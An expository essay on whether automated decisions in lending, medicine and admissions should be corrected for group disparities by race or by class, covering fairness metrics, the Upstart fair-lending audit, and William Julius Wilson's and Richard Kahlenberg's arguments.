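# Class or race in correcting algorithms: William Julius Wilson's argument and the evidence on income and neighbourhood measures

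## How automated decisions are corrected for group disparities

Banks, hospitals, universities and courts score people with statistical models and use the scores to decide who gets a loan, a place, a medical test or release before trial. The results are often worse for some racial groups than for others. Researchers and regulators have developed many corrections, and the standard ones use race at some stage. Others propose using class instead, meaning income, wealth, education or neighbourhood, and often cite the American sociologist William Julius Wilson. The choice between race and class is partly moral and partly technical.

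Upstart, an American platform for consumer loans, relies on machine learning. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The groups feared that Upstart's use of educational data would count against people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. According to Relman Colfax, the model first takes in *features*, which are facts about the applicant such as credit-bureau records and education. Its *target*, the outcome it is trained to predict, is default or early repayment, and its estimate of how likely these are is the *score*. A pricing program turns the score into an interest rate, and the last stage refuses anyone whose rate is above the *cut-off*, the highest rate that any eligible bank allows.

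Upstart's lending model does not use race as a feature, but Relman Colfax found that Black applicants were approved less often than white ones. The firm measured the gap with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group. In the first quarter of 2021, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the firm's threshold for a gap large enough to investigate. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found it below that threshold again in early 2022. The firm did not call the gap illegal, and in its experience many credit models show one for at least some group. Upstart called the problem "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", as National Mortgage News reported in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

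### Why leaving race out does not remove it

A model can recover race from other features. A feature that stands in for another because the two are correlated is called a *proxy*, and the usual example is postcode for race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these ways of predicting a protected attribute "redundant encodings". The textbook chapter *Classification* illustrates them with browsing histories. A visit to Pinterest is only weak evidence that the visitor is a woman, but many such signals together identify gender rather accurately. If a developer deletes the gender column and retrains the model, it will compute nearly the same thing from the remaining features.

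Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports a search for close proxies, meaning features whose predictive value comes solely or largely from their correlation with a protected characteristic. None of the individual features looked likely to be a close proxy for race, but the test could not examine the combinations of features that such a model forms internally, so it may have missed some proxies. Even a model that uses neither race nor close proxies for it will refuse a larger share of Black applicants if they have less wealth on average and wealth itself helps people repay.

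Hardt and colleagues proved that data on race, scores and outcomes cannot always show whether a model relies on a proxy for race. They compared two models that predict repayment. The first relies partly on something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which is related to repayment only through its link with race. The second uses wealth, which in their example determines the chance of repayment whatever the applicant's race. Only the first looks like racial profiling, yet they built numerical versions of the two in which race, scores and outcomes have the same joint distribution, so no test on those three quantities can tell them apart. Access to the features hardly helps unless the analyst also makes assumptions about what causes what. This result is awkward for class measures, because someone who defends income as a genuine measure of risk and someone who attacks it as a proxy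 for race may be looking at identical numbers.

### Three measures of a fair result

G is the applicant's group, and R is the applicant's score, treated here as the chance of repaying. D = 1 means the lender approves the application, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates in all groups:

Pr(D = 1 | G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | G = b)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, makes the same comparison but only among people who would repay:

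Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. Of the people in any group who have score r, a share r should repay:

Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = r

Some invented counts show how the three come apart.

| Score | Group a: applicants | Group a: would repay | Group b: applicants | Group b: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 20 | 18 |
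| 60% | 25 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| 20% | 15 | 3 | 55 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 100 | 44 |

The score is calibrated because a score of 90 means a 90 percent chance of repaying in both groups, and each lower score also matches the chance of repaying in both groups. If the lender approves only the top row, it accepts 60 people from group a and 20 from group b, so demographic parity fails. Equal opportunity also fails, because 54 of the 72 good borrowers in group a get loans (75 percent), compared with 18 of the 44 in group b (41 percent).

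The lender lowers the cut-off for group b to a score of 60. It then accepts 45 people, including 33 of the 44 good borrowers. This is 75 percent, the same share as in group a, so equal opportunity holds, but the approval rates are still 60 and 45 percent. To close that gap, the lender would have to make 15 more loans in the bottom row, where only three of the 15 borrowers would repay. The share of group b's good borrowers who get loans would then rise to 82 percent, and equal opportunity would no longer hold because group b would be favoured.

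All of this follows from the bottom line of the table, where 72 percent of one group would repay and 44 percent of the other. A calibrated score must average 72 in the first group and 44 in the second, so it cannot have the same distribution in both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a further conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required a calibrated score that also gives good borrowers the same average in both groups, and bad borrowers the same average in both. Let p be the share of a group that repays, y the average score of its good borrowers and x that of its bad ones. Calibration then means that

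p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

in each group. If p differs between the groups while x and y do not, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Equal opportunity alone asks for less than this, which is why the lender in the example could reach it with a calibrated score, at the price of two different cut-offs.

Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They found that, among people who did not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under a single cut-off. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses the same data to examine the most accurate decision rule that calibrated scores allow. Among the people this rule would approve, 91 percent of white people and 79 percent of Black people did not default. Making approval and refusal equally reliable for both groups lowered overall accuracy from 88.2 to 86.8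 percent.

Demographic parity has drawn the most criticism of the three. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever groups repay at different rates. The second objection assumes that the recorded outcome fairly measures what people deserve. Someone who sees unequal repayment as a product of past discrimination has less reason to accept the objection.

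### Where a correction enters

A developer can change the data before training. Shortly before the monitoring began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' entrance-test scores to grouping them by their graduates' earnings. It then compared minority-serving colleges only with each other. Upstart defined these as colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to the same minority group. If a minority-serving college's graduates earn 10 percent more than the average for such colleges, the model treats it as 10 percent above the average for all colleges. This correction is hard to classify as based on class or race, because graduates' earnings are close to a class measure and the adjustment depends on the racial make-up of the student body, but the model does not use the applicant's own race. Relman Colfax did not test how the change affected approvals.

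Disparities can also be reduced during training. Relman Colfax tried many combinations of Upstart's features, retrained the model on each, and compared accuracy and approval gaps. It found an alternative that would probably have been workable and would have narrowed the gap for Black applicants. Upstart and the firm then disagreed on how much accuracy an alternative could lose, and Upstart kept its stricter standard. Upstart reports that it has since adopted adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections. Both methods use race to develop the model, but the finished model does not take race as an input.

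The developer can instead leave the model alone and adjust the cut-offs, as the lender in the table did. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this for any existing score with the least loss in performance. The method needs no retraining and works even on models whose inner workings nobody outside the company can see. The common objection is that it openly treats people differently by group. Upstart proposed a related change to its pricing, which would give lower interest rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by census tract. Relman Colfax and the advocacy groups declined to endorse the plan but took no view on its merits.

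### Predictor, basis of correction, audit category

Race and class can each play three roles in automated decision-making. Either can be a predictor, one of the features from which the model computes a score. Either can be the basis of a correction, the variable that determines whose cut-off or price changes. Or either can be an audit category, used only to group the results after decisions are made.

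American credit law, with limited exceptions, forbids lenders to use race as a predictor. The ban does not cover auditing by race, which was necessary to find the gap at Upstart. Upstart did not know its applicants' race, so the audit estimated it from surnames and addresses. An applicant with an estimated 50 percent chance of being Black and 50 percent chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group.

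A correction that uses class to narrow a racial gap treats class as a proxy for race, and how well it works depends on how closely the two match. *Proxy Fairness* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2018) tested corrections based on proxies, though not class. In one test, a model was meant to recommend small, medium and large local businesses in the right proportions. Correcting by the number of user-uploaded photos, a rough proxy for size, cut the average error from 9.3 to 6.6 percentage points, while correcting by size itself cut it to 0.3. The paper also showed that a poorly matched proxy can leave the protected group worse off than no correction. A class-based correction therefore still needs an audit by race where race is the concern.

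The term "class-based" is also ambiguous. A developer might add income to the model's features or use it to decide who gets a lower cut-off. In lending, these two uses of income tend to work against each other.

### When high risk brings care, and when it brings refusal

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, trained models of diabetes risk on survey and laboratory data from 18,000 American adults. They assumed that screening was worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5 percent. A model using only age and body mass index put a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15 percent, too low for screening, although close to 2 percent of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. Under this model, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a screening likely to benefit them, while about 9 percent of white patients would be screened when the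 expected benefit did not justify it. Adding race as a predictor removed the systematic error. Because a high score leads to care here, a feature that raises a high-risk group's scores benefits that group.

Suppose a clinic and a bank both add neighbourhood deprivation to their risk models. Suppose also that people in poor areas have more diabetes than their age and weight would suggest, and default more often than their credit records would suggest. Both models then assign them a higher risk, so the clinic tests more of them and the bank refuses loans to more of them.

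The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, alleged that the lender Earnest had used the average default rate at each applicant's college in its lending model. That rate includes neither an applicant's race nor their own behaviour, but it allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A bank that wants to use class to help poor applicants has to treat it as a reason for a lower cut-off or a lower price, rather than as a predictor of default. The same applies to detention before trial, where a high risk score can keep someone in jail.

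Demographic parity also has a different effect in medicine. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that equal screening rates would mean testing white patients once their risk reached about 1 percent, but Asian patients only once it reached about 2.5 percent. Asian patients, the higher-risk group, would therefore miss tests they need.

### The usual measures of class

Household income is the money a household receives in a year. Wealth is what a household owns minus what it owes. Parental education is how far a person's parents went in school. Occupation ranks people by the pay or standing of their jobs. An area deprivation index ranks small areas by census measures of income, education, employment and housing, so all residents of an area get the same value, whether they are rich or poor. Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's or household's combined position on income, wealth, education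 and occupation.

Income, neighbourhood measures and race could each serve as a predictor, as the basis of a correction or as an audit category. The best variable for a correction may depend on its goal. A bank that wants to approve equal shares of two groups and a clinic that wants accurate risk estimates may well need different variables.

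## What Wilson argued about race and class, and what he later changed

In *The Declining Significance of Race* (1978), Wilson, then a sociologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to explain why educated Black Americans were moving into better jobs while poor Black Americans fell further behind. People now cite his argument in favour of class-based correction, but he was not writing about selection rules. He gave most of his policy advice later, and he changed some of it.

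Later commentators tend to confuse three of Wilson's claims. The historical claim is that class overtook race as the main influence on Black Americans' prospects at work. The distributive claim is that racial preferences mostly help the better-off members of a racial group. The political claim, which he made in 1990, is that programmes open to everyone win more support than programmes for minorities. By 2011 he had amended the historical claim, kept the distributive one and abandoned the political one.

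### The thesis of 1978

Wilson divided American race relations into three periods. During and just after slavery, southern planters controlled the economy and used the law to protect that control. In the industrial period, from the last quarter of the nineteenth century to roughly the New Deal of the 1930s, white workers pushed for segregation to shut out Black competitors, and northern employers hired Black workers to break strikes. Racial oppression limited nearly all Black people in these first two periods, so class differences among them mattered little.

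After the Second World War, governments began to pass laws against discrimination. Corporations and public agencies took on more salaried staff, and good jobs came to depend on education. The share of Black men in low-paid service, unskilled and farm work fell from close to 80 percent in 1940 to 36 percent in 1970. Black people with schooling could get office jobs, helped by affirmative action (measures that favour under-represented groups in hiring and admissions). Those without schooling found fewer and fewer decent jobs in the central cities. Wilson concluded that class had become "more important than race in determining black life-chances", meaning prospects of jobs, income and advancement.

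This claim is narrower than the title suggests. Wilson compared the influence of race in the 1970s with its influence in earlier periods. He did not say that race had stopped mattering or that class alone predicts how a life turns out. He also limited the comparison to the economy. Black and white people still fought over schools, housing and city politics, but he thought these conflicts did less to decide who got ahead. About a third of Black Americans belonged to what he called the underclass, which he attributed more to past racial oppression than to discrimination at the time.

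Wilson's classes also differed from the class measures a developer might use in a model. In *The Political Economy of Race* (1981) he sorted people by occupation. White-collar workers, craftsmen and foremen made up the middle class, semiskilled operatives the working class, and unskilled labourers and domestic workers the lower class, with the poorest and the long-term jobless at the bottom. He assumed that these groups matched income or schooling only roughly. He did not define any class by household wealth or neighbourhood deprivation, so citing him to support a correction by postcode goes well beyond his argument.

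A simple equation helps to show what the thesis implies. Let J be a person's job prospects and C their class position, with higher values for people who are better off, and let B be 1 for a Black person and 0 for a white one:

J = a + b·C − c·B

Here b measures the advantage of class and c the penalty for being Black. Wilson claimed that differences in C among Black people had come to affect J more than c does. That can be true even if c is still large. A developer who wants to replace race with class in a predictive model needs the stronger condition that c is close to zero once C is known.

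In census figures that Wilson used, 17 percent of both Black and white families with incomes below $5,000 had a member aged 18 to 24 in college in 1974. Among families with incomes of $15,000 or more, the figure was 42 percent for Black families and 50 percent for white families. The gap between the lowest and highest income bands was therefore 25 percentage points for Black families, while the gap between Black and white families was zero in the lowest band and eight points in the highest. This pattern fits Wilson's thesis well, but a model that used only income would still have overestimated college attendance in well-off Black families.

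### The first critics and Wilson's replies

Charles Willie, a professor of education and urban studies at Harvard, took the opposite view in an article titled *The inclining significance of race* (1978). The journal *Society* printed it in the same issue as Wilson's summary of his argument, *The declining significance of race* (1978).

In *The Changing, But Not Declining, Significance of Race* (1979), the social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew criticised Wilson's logic. He accepted that the gap between trained and untrained Black workers was widening, but pointed out that economists had said so since the mid-1960s without concluding that race mattered less. He thought Wilson wrongly assumed that if class predicts more, race must predict less. In the equation, b can rise without c falling. Pettigrew also checked the fifteen tables in Wilson's book and found only two that combined race and class,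 one on unemployment and one on whether children lived with their own parents. Both showed strong effects of race and of class, with no decline in the effect of race.

Two of Pettigrew's other objections matter for later arguments about class measures. He thought it wrong to treat the economy as separate from housing and schools, since Wilson had himself described how living in declining cities harmed Black workers. He also warned that researchers who compare Black and white people with the same education, occupation or income are not comparing people in the same social position, because they ignore wealth and how recently a family reached the middle class. He estimated that more than 90 percent of Black middle-class families were in their first generation in the middle class.

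Wilson replied to such critics in 1981. He complained that many of them used figures from a single year, or at most from the previous decade, to refute a claim about long-term historical change. He agreed that the Black middle class was still well behind the white one in wealth and security, but he attributed this gap to the legacy of earlier discrimination as well as to whatever discrimination remained. He thought critics who attributed all of it to current discrimination were confusing the two.

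He also broke down by the sex of the family head a statistic they often cited, that the median income of Black families fell from 61 percent of the white median in 1969 to 59 percent in 1978. Among families headed by men, the ratio rose from 72 to 80 percent. The overall ratio fell because the share of Black families headed by women grew from 28 to 40 percent, and these families had a median income of $5,888, compared with $15,578 for Black families headed by men. Wilson attributed their growing number largely to the shortage of decent jobs for poorly trained men, which he saw as a problem of class.

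The point about single-year figures is sound, but it does not really answer Pettigrew, who asked for evidence that the influence of race itself had shrunk. Wilson asserted that race mattered less than in 1940, 1950 or 1960. Other researchers later supplied better evidence for this.

### What the tests found

Wilson counted nearly eight hundred empirical articles that had discussed the book by 2011, and he thought most of them missed its argument. In *The Declining Significance of Race: Revisited & Revised* (2011), he picked out those he believed had tested the argument properly, including several that contradicted it.

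The sociologist Michael Hout compared surveys of Black men from 1962 and 1973. Over those years, class came to affect Black men's careers much as it affected white men's, and the men from the most advantaged backgrounds rose furthest. Earlier research had found almost no such pattern. Until about 1960, discrimination was so severe that neither wealth nor poverty made much difference to what Black men could achieve or pass on. Hout also found that government had provided more of the new middle-class jobs than private employers had, and Wilson admitted he had underplayed government's role.

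Hout's surveys were conducted close together, before and after the main civil rights laws. Arthur Sakamoto and Jessie Tzeng covered a much longer period, using census records from 1940 and 1990 on native-born men aged 25 to 64. They took account of work experience, schooling and region. The disadvantage of being Black was smaller in 1990 than in 1940 at every level of education. For the vast majority of Black men, race had a larger effect on occupation than education did in 1940, but education had the larger effect by 1990. Wilson regarded this as support for his thesis, and it does meet Pettigrew's demand, because it shows the effect of race falling as well as the effect of class rising. The sample left out women, prisoners and men who had dropped out of the labour force, so it misses many of the people Wilson was most worried about. Because the study used only two census years, it also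 can't show how the trend changed between them.

Melvin Thomas used the Current Population Survey, the federal government's regular household survey, and found that highly educated Black people were further behind comparable white people than less educated Black people were. If class were replacing race, one would expect the reverse. Wilson objected that Thomas had mixed younger and older graduates. Older Black graduates had entered teaching and social work when corporations would not hire them, so they earned much less than white graduates of their age. Younger Black graduates were studying business and engineering and had come close to equal pay.

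Thomas (2024), in *Anything But Race*, interprets the same age pattern differently, and lists Willie among several researchers who had done so before him. On this reading, young Black workers have always earned nearly as much as young white workers, because most people start on low pay. Discrimination in training and promotion then widens the gap over a career. A single survey can't show which account is right. If Black graduates of 30 earn about as much as white graduates of the same age, and Black graduates of 55 earn far less than their white peers, the older group may have faced a worse labour market when young, or the younger group may not yet have been passed over for promotion.

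One way to separate them is to follow the same people for decades. Another, which answers only half the question, is to compare young workers at different dates and see whether each new group starts closer to equality. The sociologists In Soo Son, Suzanne Model and Gene Fisher took the second approach, using data on young men from 1968 to 1981 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which tracks American families over time. By 1981, young Black graduates earned as much as white ones. Black men without a high school diploma earned 57 percent as much as Black graduates in 1974, but only 36.6 percent as much in 1981. These findings are close to what Wilson had described, though the three warned that the graduates' parity would last only if the government stayed committed to affirmative action.

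Silvia Cancio, David Evans and David Maume used the same panel study to compare young workers in 1976 and 1985. After they controlled for other characteristics, they found that the effect of race on hourly wages had grown, as had the share of the racial wage gap that differences in measured qualifications could not explain. They attributed this unexplained share to discrimination and blamed its growth on the government's retreat from enforcement in the 1980s. That interpretation is debatable, because the unexplained share also includes the effects of everything the researchers failed to measure. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in the importance of race.

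Wilson then calculated Black men's earnings as a percentage of white men's among workers aged 25 to 29 with college degrees. The figure fell from 93 percent in 1977 to 73.2 percent in 1987, recovered to 82.5 percent in 1997 and slipped to 79.6 percent in 2007. Young Black male graduates in 2007 therefore started further behind their white peers than those in 1977 had. These figures do not test what Thomas says about careers, because every group was the same age. In 1978 Wilson had seen little evidence that the gains of educated Black people would be reversed, but he now conceded that his optimism about the movement against job discrimination had been unfounded.

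Wilson's claim that class divisions were growing among Black Americans held up better. Between 1975 and 2007, the average income of the poorest fifth of Black families fell by 8.9 percent after inflation, while that of the richest fifth rose by 69.9 percent. Class divisions therefore widened during a period when young Black graduates lost ground to white ones, which is roughly what Pettigrew had said could happen.

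The thesis does not extend easily to where people live. Wilson cites the urban planner Lance Freeman, who found that better-off Black people generally live in better-off neighbourhoods, but that this link did not strengthen between 1970 and 2000.

Wilson's argument holds up only as a claim about long periods. Race mattered less for Black men's occupations in 1990 than in 1940, and schooling mattered more. There is little support for the idea that race kept losing importance after the late 1970s, and Wilson no longer claimed that it did.

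### Who gains from a racial preference

Wilson took the distributive claim from the political scientist James Fishkin, author of *Justice, Equal Opportunity and the Family* (1983), and set it out in *Race-Neutral Programs and the Democratic Coalition* (1990), an article for The American Prospect. Fishkin argued that if a society removes its racial barriers and selects people only on individual merit, the minority members who gain most will be those with stable families, money and good schools, because these advantages help them compete. He argued that racial preferences also favour the more advantaged, because selectors still choose the best-qualified candidates within the favoured group, and children of its more advantaged families are over-represented among those candidates.

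The lending table in the previous section shows the same pattern. The lower cut-off for group b lets in 25 more people, all from the middle row, and none of the 55 applicants in the bottom row. If low scores go with poverty, as they often will, the correction passes over the poorest members of the group it was meant to help.

Wilson credited affirmative action with a sharp increase in the number of Black students and professionals. He also quoted a former civil rights official, William Taylor, who pointed out that much of the effort had gone into police work, construction and factory crafts, and that many minority medical students in the 1970s came from poor families. Wilson answered that such programmes had selected the poor people with the most educational and social resources, which he called "creaming", and that few residents of inner-city ghettos had benefited.

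The same argument counts against class-based preferences, although Wilson did not draw that conclusion in 1990. Any rule that lowers a cut-off favours the people just below it. If a bank lowers its cut-off for applicants with low incomes, the extra loans go to those who were already close to approval.

Kenneth Tollett wrote to the magazine in protest. In *Racism and Race-Conscious Remedies* (1991), he compared the complaint to criticising penicillin because it does not cure cancer. A policy can be worth having even if it mainly helps middle-class Black people, provided that they too face discrimination. This seems right as far as it goes. Fishkin's argument shows whom a preference is likely to miss, but not that its recipients had no claim to it. Wilson later relied on much the same distinction.

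### The political advice of 1990

The 1990 article was mainly advice to the Democratic Party, which had lost three presidential elections in a row. Wilson argued that many white voters had turned against programmes that seemed to benefit only minorities, rather than against Black people as such. He wanted Democrats to put more emphasis on full employment, job training, health care, child care, better public schools, and the prevention of crime and drug abuse. Poor Black Americans would gain a great deal from these policies because so many needed jobs and services, but white families would gain too and might vote for them.

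None of these remedies gives applicants a preference in selection. Wilson did not suggest that a university should add points for low family income, or that an employer should favour applicants from poor districts. His closest proposal, in a section headed "Non-Racial Affirmative Action", was to provide extra social services to the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, whatever their residents' race. That rule chooses places by need, as an area deprivation index does, but it is used to provide services to a neighbourhood rather than to decide which of two applicants gets a job.

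Tollett doubted that the strategy would work even politically. If white hostility was as strong as he believed, white voters would also resist universal programmes once they noticed how much Black people gained from them. He accused Wilson of avoiding the problem of racism and argued that governments could pursue both kinds of policy at once.

People on both sides of the present debate overlook Wilson's 1991 reply in The American Prospect. In it, he said that he had never proposed replacing race-specific programmes, only shifting the emphasis towards race-neutral ones. He added that he would recommend the same strategy even if racism disappeared, because ending discrimination would not bring back factory jobs or train anyone for the jobs that replaced them.

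### What he withdrew in 2011

At the end of his 2011 essay, Wilson recalled having believed that affirmative action would keep improving the prospects of educated Black people by itself, and that attention should therefore shift to class-based, race-neutral programmes. He then wrote, "I no longer support this view." In an interview with The American Prospect (2011), he also withdrew his political argument that a colour-blind agenda was the most realistic way to get laws passed. He now wanted Democrats to press for both race-specific and race-neutral programmes and to talk openly about race while doing so.

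One of his reasons came from the wage studies. He had treated the progress of Black graduates as secure, but it turned out to depend on government. When white opposition to affirmative action grew in the 1980s and enforcement weakened, corporate hiring and promotion may have changed too, and better-off Black workers had the most to lose. He therefore concluded that race-specific programmes would be necessary for the foreseeable future to protect existing gains.

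The other reason is about measurement, and is the part of the essay most relevant to class-based correction. Wilson wrote that standard measures of socioeconomic status understate the differences between Black and white families. White parents have substantially more assets than Black parents who report the same income, and have usually attended better schools and colleges than Black parents with the same amount of schooling. Children's test scores also depend partly on their grandparents' position, so the effects of greater equality may take several generations to appear fully. A college that relied on ordinary criteria such as entrance-test scores would therefore turn away many Black applicants from middle-income families in favour of white applicants whose families appeared equally well off by standard measures. Pettigrew had made a large part of this argument in 1979, when he criticised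 controls that ignored wealth and recent arrival in the middle class.

A bonus for low income would not solve the problem Wilson describes. A Black applicant from a middle-income family would get no bonus and would still compete against white applicants with more family wealth and better schools. Wilson mostly asserts these hidden differences in a few sentences of his essay, and how large they are today is a separate question.

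Wilson kept the distributive claim. His 2011 essay repeats that affirmative action is not designed to solve the problems of poor Black people, who need employers competing for workers and, in the worst-hit areas, government-created jobs. He stopped believing that the emphasis should move from race to class, but he still recommended class-based programmes alongside race-based ones, so anyone who cites him as an opponent of class-based help has misread him too.

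### Affirmative opportunity

Wilson made his clearest statement on selection a year later, in *Race and Affirming Opportunity in the Barack Obama Era* (2012). He considered class-based affirmative action as a response to conservatives who wanted to abolish racial preferences, and argued that it would not adequately replace race-based affirmative action. His alternative was "affirmative opportunity", in which selectors would judge each candidate's merit by flexible criteria, without quotas or numerical guidelines.

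One of his three examples was the University of Michigan Law School's admissions programme, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2003, two decades before it ruled against race-conscious admissions. Another was his own appointment at the University of Chicago in the early 1970s, under a kind of affirmative action that considered his potential.

There is some evidence for the third, the University of California at Irvine, which Wilson had already described in The American Prospect's *Affirming Opportunity* (2001). From 1997 Irvine judged applicants on cultural awareness, honours, specialised knowledge and similar criteria as well as grades and tests, on the reasoning that students who are more involved in their education are more likely to succeed. Susan Wilbur and Marguerite Bonous-Hammarth compared the class Irvine actually admitted with the one it would have admitted by grades and test scores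 alone. The flexible criteria brought significant gains for under-represented groups, particularly African Americans, American Indians and Chicanos.

That comparison is not enough to support Wilson's argument. It shows that broader criteria admitted more minority students than a ranking by grades and scores, but it does not compare those criteria with a preference for low-income applicants, which is the policy he was rejecting, or with an explicit preference by race.

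Affirmative opportunity also doesn't fit neatly into the usual choice between correcting by race and correcting by class. Irvine's criteria changed the evidence it used to judge applicants, much as a lender might add new features to a model, and no group needed a separate cut-off. Wilson still proposed them with racial inequality in mind. A developer could copy the approach by looking for better signs of ability than the usual scores and then auditing the results by race, but an admissions officer's judgement of an unusual file would be harder to copy.

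### From public policy to a scoring model

The distributive claim applies almost unchanged to automated decisions, because a cut-off works the same way for loans as for university places. A bank that lowers its cut-off for Black applicants can check the incomes of the people approved as a result. If most of them are well-off, Fishkin's argument holds in that case. The bank may reasonably accept this result if it is trying to equalise approval rates between groups, but if it is trying to reach poor Black households, it needs a different method.

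Wilson's historical claim applies only partly to correcting algorithms. It gives a developer good reason to expect class to predict jobs and earnings, and to expect large differences among people of the same race. It does not justify assuming that race is irrelevant once a model includes income, and Wilson's later doubts about standard class measures count against that assumption. He was also writing about men's occupations, so a developer predicting diabetes or loan default needs separate evidence on how race and class combine.

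Wilson's political claim is about public spending. He hoped that full employment and public health care would win broad support because they can benefit nearly everyone at once. A university with a fixed number of places cannot do the same, because any place it gives to a poor applicant is one that somebody else does not get. Job creation and training also change people's circumstances before they apply, whereas a correction changes how an institution treats their applications. A class-based cut-off might still be more popular than a racial one, but Wilson's 1990 article is not evidence that it would be.

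## The case for correcting by class or neighbourhood

Wilson argued in 2012 that class-based preferences could not adequately replace racial ones. The American policy scholar Richard Kahlenberg has argued since the mid-1990s that they can, and that they would be fairer. He writes mostly about university admissions, but some computer scientists have independently reached related views about algorithms. Both complain that race is a coarse measure of disadvantage. A rule that favours a racial group treats a surgeon's daughter the same as the daughter of a long-unemployed man, and it gives nothing to a poor classmate of another race.

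### Kahlenberg's compromise

Kahlenberg (1996), in *Getting Beyond Racial Preferences*, argued that doing nothing about past discrimination leaves its effects in place, but that racial preferences sort people by race even though their goal is a society that does not. He proposed giving preferences to disadvantaged people of any race instead. Because slavery and segregation left Black Americans disproportionately poor, they would gain disproportionately. Poor white applicants would gain too, but rich Black applicants would gain nothing. He noted that Martin Luther King had proposed a Bill of Rights for the Disadvantaged on much the same reasoning.

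In an interview with The Assembly, he described a "test of fairness" for admissions, in which a university judges each applicant's record in light of the obstacles they faced. If two applicants both score 1,300 on the SAT, the American entrance test, but one attended a poor school and the other had a private tutor, the first has probably shown more ability. This is partly a claim about measurement, since it implies that the same score can reflect different levels of ability.

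In *Why Labor Should Support Class-Based Affirmative Action*, Kahlenberg uses estimates by Anthony Carnevale of Georgetown University to show the size of the obstacles. Carnevale estimated that the most disadvantaged children score 399 points lower on the SAT's maths and verbal sections than the most advantaged, and that racial disadvantage lowers scores by another 56 points. Selective universities, however, gave more weight to race than to economic disadvantage. According to research by William Bowen and others, belonging to an under-represented minority raised an applicant's chance of admission by 28 percentage points, while coming from a low-income family did not raise it.

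The 399 points separate the two ends of a scale that adds up parental schooling, income, wealth, neighbourhood poverty and more, whereas the 56 points for race are a single difference. Few pairs of applicants are at opposite ends of that scale, so the figures do not show that class matters seven times as much as race in an ordinary comparison. Black and white families with equal incomes also differ in wealth and neighbourhood, so some of the estimated effect of class may result from race. Even so, the figures make it hard to defend giving class no weight.

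Kahlenberg also uses the distributive claim that Wilson took from Fishkin. At the selective campuses that Bowen and Derek Bok studied, 86 percent of Black students came from the middle or upper class, though the white students were richer still. On the Washington Monthly podcast *Can Economic Affirmative Action Replace DEI?*, Kahlenberg recalled that Barack Obama had said his own daughters should not get a preference. Julie Park, who debated him on the labour essay, replied that middle-class minority students matter to a campus because they share something with both poorer minority students and middle-class white students. Kahlenberg accepts that race still matters but denies that this makes racial preferences the right response.

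Kahlenberg wants colleges to consider more than income. In *The Rise of Economic Affirmative Action*, Kahlenberg and Shannon (2026) report that Black households have about 60 percent of the annual income of white households but only about 10 percent of the wealth. They add that middle-income Black Americans typically live in neighbourhoods with more poverty than low-income white Americans do. A preference that counts only income would therefore treat a Black and a white applicant with the same income as equally disadvantaged, although the Black applicant has usually had less help. Counting more than income partly answers Wilson's 2011 objection, because his middle-income Black applicant might get some credit for low wealth or a poor neighbourhood.

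Few colleges have tried this fuller version. The law school at the University of California, Los Angeles began asking applicants about family wealth in the late 1990s, after the state banned racial preferences, but Kahlenberg and Shannon found little sign that others had followed. They instead examined what changed after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. The share of students eligible for Pell Grants, federal grants for low- and middle-income families, rose at 15 of 18 selective institutions. Over the same period, the Black share of first-year students at top-ranked universities fell from 7.6 percent in 2021–23 to 5.2 percent in 2025, though only eleven universities had reported by then. Fortune (2025) likewise reported that many elite campuses had become less racially diverse as they enrolled more low-income students. Kahlenberg believes the declines would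 otherwise have been steeper, but he and Shannon concede that the effect on racial diversity is unclear.

The test of fairness works where a score is supposed to measure ability and hardship has lowered the score. It suits bank lending less well. If a poor applicant's chance of repaying is 60 percent, that figure already includes the effect of hardship, so the bank cannot argue that the true chance is 70 percent. It would have to defend a lower cut-off as a way of sharing credit more widely.

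### Unstable racial categories

Another objection to race-based correction concerns the data. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that race is a rank assigned by institutions and other people, not a fixed property of a person. American officials have changed the categories repeatedly. The 1890 census counted "mulattoes" and "quadroons", the 1900 census dropped both, and the 1910 and 1920 censuses brought back "mulatto". From 1930 anyone with known African ancestry counted as Negro, and since 2000 people have been able to choose more than one race. In 1923 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian-born man, because it held that he was not white, even if he was Caucasian.

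Studies of algorithms also depend on how people are classified by race. When journalists at ProPublica tested COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, for racial bias, they took defendants' race from the Broward County Sheriff's Office. Researchers then argued for years about the tool's errors, but hardly anyone asked how the sheriff's staff had decided who was Black. Kahlenberg and Shannon give a more recent example. Yale's entering class of 2025 was 8 percent Black by the federal method, which counts multiracial students separately, and 12 percent Black if students with some Black heritage count as Black. Whether an admissions process passes an audit could depend on which method the auditor uses.

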